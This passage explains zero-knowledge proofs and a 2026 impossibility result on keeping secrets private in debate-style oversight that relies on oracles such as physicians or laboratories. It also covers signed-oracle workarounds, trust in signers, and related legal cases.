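All of these court procedures require somebody to read the secret or trust a description of it. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof sometimes avoids both. A prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier learns nothing else. For example, people can prove they are adults without revealing their names or dates of birth.

A simple version uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind judge who doubts that they differ. The judge holds one in each hand, puts both behind their back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Alice looks at the balls again and says whether the judge swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the judge is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't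 know which ball is red.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, zero-knowledge proofs exist for every claim that a computer could check quickly if it had the secret. But software alone can't check the claims about the medical records and the molecule, because somebody has to ask a physician or run a laboratory test. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether zero-knowledge proofs can cover these claims too.

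In this model, the physician or laboratory is an oracle that both the prover and the verifier can consult. The secret is the cryptographic witness, meaning data that proves the claim when someone checks it. The employee's medical records are the witness for the public claim "fit to work at heights", and the drug's molecular structure is the witness for the claim that it has certain properties.

Chiesa and colleagues also consider a weaker aim, witness hiding. The verifier may learn something about the secret but must not be able to work out the whole witness, or find a different one that would also pass. If the buyer learned the molecule's weight, the proof would no longer be zero-knowledge, but it could still be witness-hiding. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this weaker aim is also impossible for some claims that depend on an oracle, even if the verifier may take much longer (but only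 polynomially longer) than it would need to check the claim with the secret in hand.

### The all-zero row

Their hard case is a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row has a label m bits long. Alice claims that at least one row contains only zeros, and her witness is that row's label. With m = 3, the table might be:

| Label | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
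| 000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here the witness is 101. The oracle holds the table and reveals one entry at a time to anyone who supplies a label and a column. In the drug example, a label is a molecule's structure, a column is a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passed.

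If the judge has the label, it can check Alice's claim by reading m entries. Otherwise it has to search, and each row has only a 1 in 2^m chance of being all zeros. With m = 100, a search through a billion rows would succeed less than once in 10^21 attempts. The table may also have no such row, with probability (1 − 1/2^m)^(2^m), which is 34% for m = 3 and about 37% for large m.

The proof that the judge must learn the label compares two situations:

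1. The table has no all-zero row, so Alice's claim is false and the judge should reject it.
2. A dishonest Alice picks a row at random and pretends that it contains only zeros. She runs the honest debater's program on this pretence and sends the judge whatever messages the program produces.
3. Now change the table so that her chosen row really does contain only zeros, and leave every other row alone. The claim is now true, an honest Alice sends exactly the same messages, and the judge should accept.
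4. The two tables differ only in that row. A judge who never looks at it sees the same messages and the same entries in both situations, so reaches the same verdict in both. One of those verdicts is wrong.

A reliable judge must therefore look at the chosen row, which requires giving the oracle the row's label, and that label is the secret. So when Alice is honest, the judge nearly always ends up with her witness.

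The exact result allows the judge occasional mistakes. Over randomly drawn tables, the chances of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and leaking a witness must add up to at least 36%. If the judge makes each kind of mistake at most 1% of the time, the witness leaks for at least 34% of all tables. The proof counts only leaks in tables with exactly one all-zero row, which make up about 37% of all tables, so at these error rates the witness leaks in more than 90% of those tables.

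### Why a second debater does not help

Debate can greatly reduce the work of checking, and Chiesa and colleagues consider two arrangements for using it to protect secrets as well. In the first, both debaters know the witness but the judge does not. This fails to keep the witness secret because either debater may be dishonest, and a dishonest debater can send the witness to the judge.

In the second, only Alice knows the witness. Bob and the judge follow the rules but may share what they saw afterwards. Chiesa and colleagues reduce this to the single-prover case by treating Bob and the judge as one verifier that runs both their programs. Alice sees no difference, and she is now the only prover. The table argument therefore applies, so Bob and the judge together can recover her label.

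This argument works only if Bob's honest strategy is efficient, because the large verifier has to run it. That excludes debates in which an honest Bob needs more than polynomial time. The argument does cover debates like doubly-efficient debate, though in its original form Alice announces her witness at the start anyway.

The choice between the two arrangements resembles the one in *A. and Others*. Giving Bob the file lets him answer it but relies on him not to leak it. Keeping the file from him makes it harder for him to answer, and in the table example it doesn't protect the secret either.

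### An oracle that signs its answers

The impossibility arises because the judge must repeat a query to check whether an answer is genuine. Chiesa and colleagues remove that need with digital signatures. The physician or laboratory holds a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check a signature. Making a new signature requires the secret key.

1. Alice sends the oracle her queries, such as questions about the medical records.
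2. The oracle returns each answer with a signature that covers both the query and the answer.
3. Alice keeps the records, the queries and the answers to herself.
4. She gives the judge a zero-knowledge proof that she has a set of validly signed answers, and that with those answers the records support her public claim.

Showing the judge the signed answers would be convincing, but it would also reveal Alice's queries, which may contain the secret. The zero-knowledge proof avoids this, and it is possible because checking signatures is an ordinary computation that doesn't involve the physician or the laboratory. To prove a false claim, Alice would have to forge a signature.

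In the version that Chiesa and colleagues analyse, one round of the proof may miss a cheat up to about three-quarters of the time, so Alice repeats it. After 128 rounds, a cheat would go undetected with a probability of about 1 in 10^16. The method assumes only that collision-resistant hash functions, a standard cryptographic tool, exist. The judge still does little work, and the method doesn't need an honest opponent.

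### How far to trust the signer

The judge and Alice depend on the signer instead. The signer sees Alice's queries, so it may see the secret itself. It must sign only genuine answers, keep the queries private and guard the signing key. For a database or an AI model, Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could do the signing. For a medical judgment or a laboratory test, the physician or laboratory would have to sign.

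When a judge inspects documents in private, both sides must trust someone who has seen what they can't. Bamberger and colleagues give an example of how such trust can go wrong. In a dispute over software, StubHub and Calendar Research gave confidential information to a neutral expert during settlement talks. When the talks failed, StubHub tried to hire the same expert as its own witness, but the court disqualified the expert.

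The signer's job is narrower than that of a court's inspector. A laboratory can sign a toxicity result without knowing what Alice and Bob disagree about, and any number of judges can later rely on the signature. But a signer that only answers Alice's queries won't notice what she failed to ask, whereas an inspector can notice that a document is incomplete or ask for a second one.

This allows selective disclosure. Alice could have the laboratory repeat a test until it passed by luck, and her proof would hide the failures because it keeps her queries secret. To prevent this, the laboratory could number its results and publish the total, and the public claim would have to cover all of them.

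Signatures also do little to protect Bob against a mistaken answer, though they help protect the judge against a forged one. A physician who misreads a scan will sign the wrong conclusion, and Bob cannot point out the mistake without seeing the scan. For the same reason, a signature would not satisfy the minimum in *A. and Others*. It could prove that an intelligence officer wrote a report about a detainee, but the detainee still would not know which dates to offer an alibi for.

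### Cases the impossibility leaves open

Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can privately check every claim that depends on an oracle, but some of these claims may still be checkable. Their table consists of independent random bits, so knowing one row doesn't help predict another. Molecules with similar structures, however, often behave similarly, and a test might use this. If a few wrong oracle answers would not change the result, a judge can check a small sample. To keep the evidence private, the judge's queries must also reveal nothing about it, but asking whether a particular molecule binds to its target reveals the whole molecule.

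Claims about digital files are much easier to prove when they need no oracle. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a working prototype for criminal cases that proves claims about investigative software while keeping the software hidden. Bamberger and colleagues suggest a similar method for statistics. An organisation would first publish a commitment, which fixes its raw data without revealing them, and then prove that its published figures follow from those data.

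The hospital could use this to prove, without showing any prescriptions, that its system caught 1,110 of 1,200 planted errors. The proof would rule out arithmetic errors and later changes to the file, but somebody could still have made up the file before sealing it. To rule that out, the machine that ran the tests would have to sign each result. Bamberger and colleagues also warn that several proofs about one file must refer to the same sealed version, and that together they may reveal more than each alone.

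Other secrets are hard to put into this form. A manufacturing process may not exist as a digital file, and two companies may not agree on what would count as proof that a program is "novel". For reviews that fit, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives conditions under which a judge can stop early without weakening the secrecy. The full review must reveal nothing to a judge who follows the rules, and the shortened record must be easy to compute from the full one.

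Confidentiality is a much weaker excuse for silence when a debater could easily prove what the evidence shows without disclosing it. In the earlier example of the test log, Alice's silence lowered the judge's belief in her patch only to about 38%, because the log might have been confidential. If she could have proved that the log was good without showing it, her silence should lower that belief to about 5%. This larger drop is justified only if the judge knows that somebody could run the test and that a signer was available.
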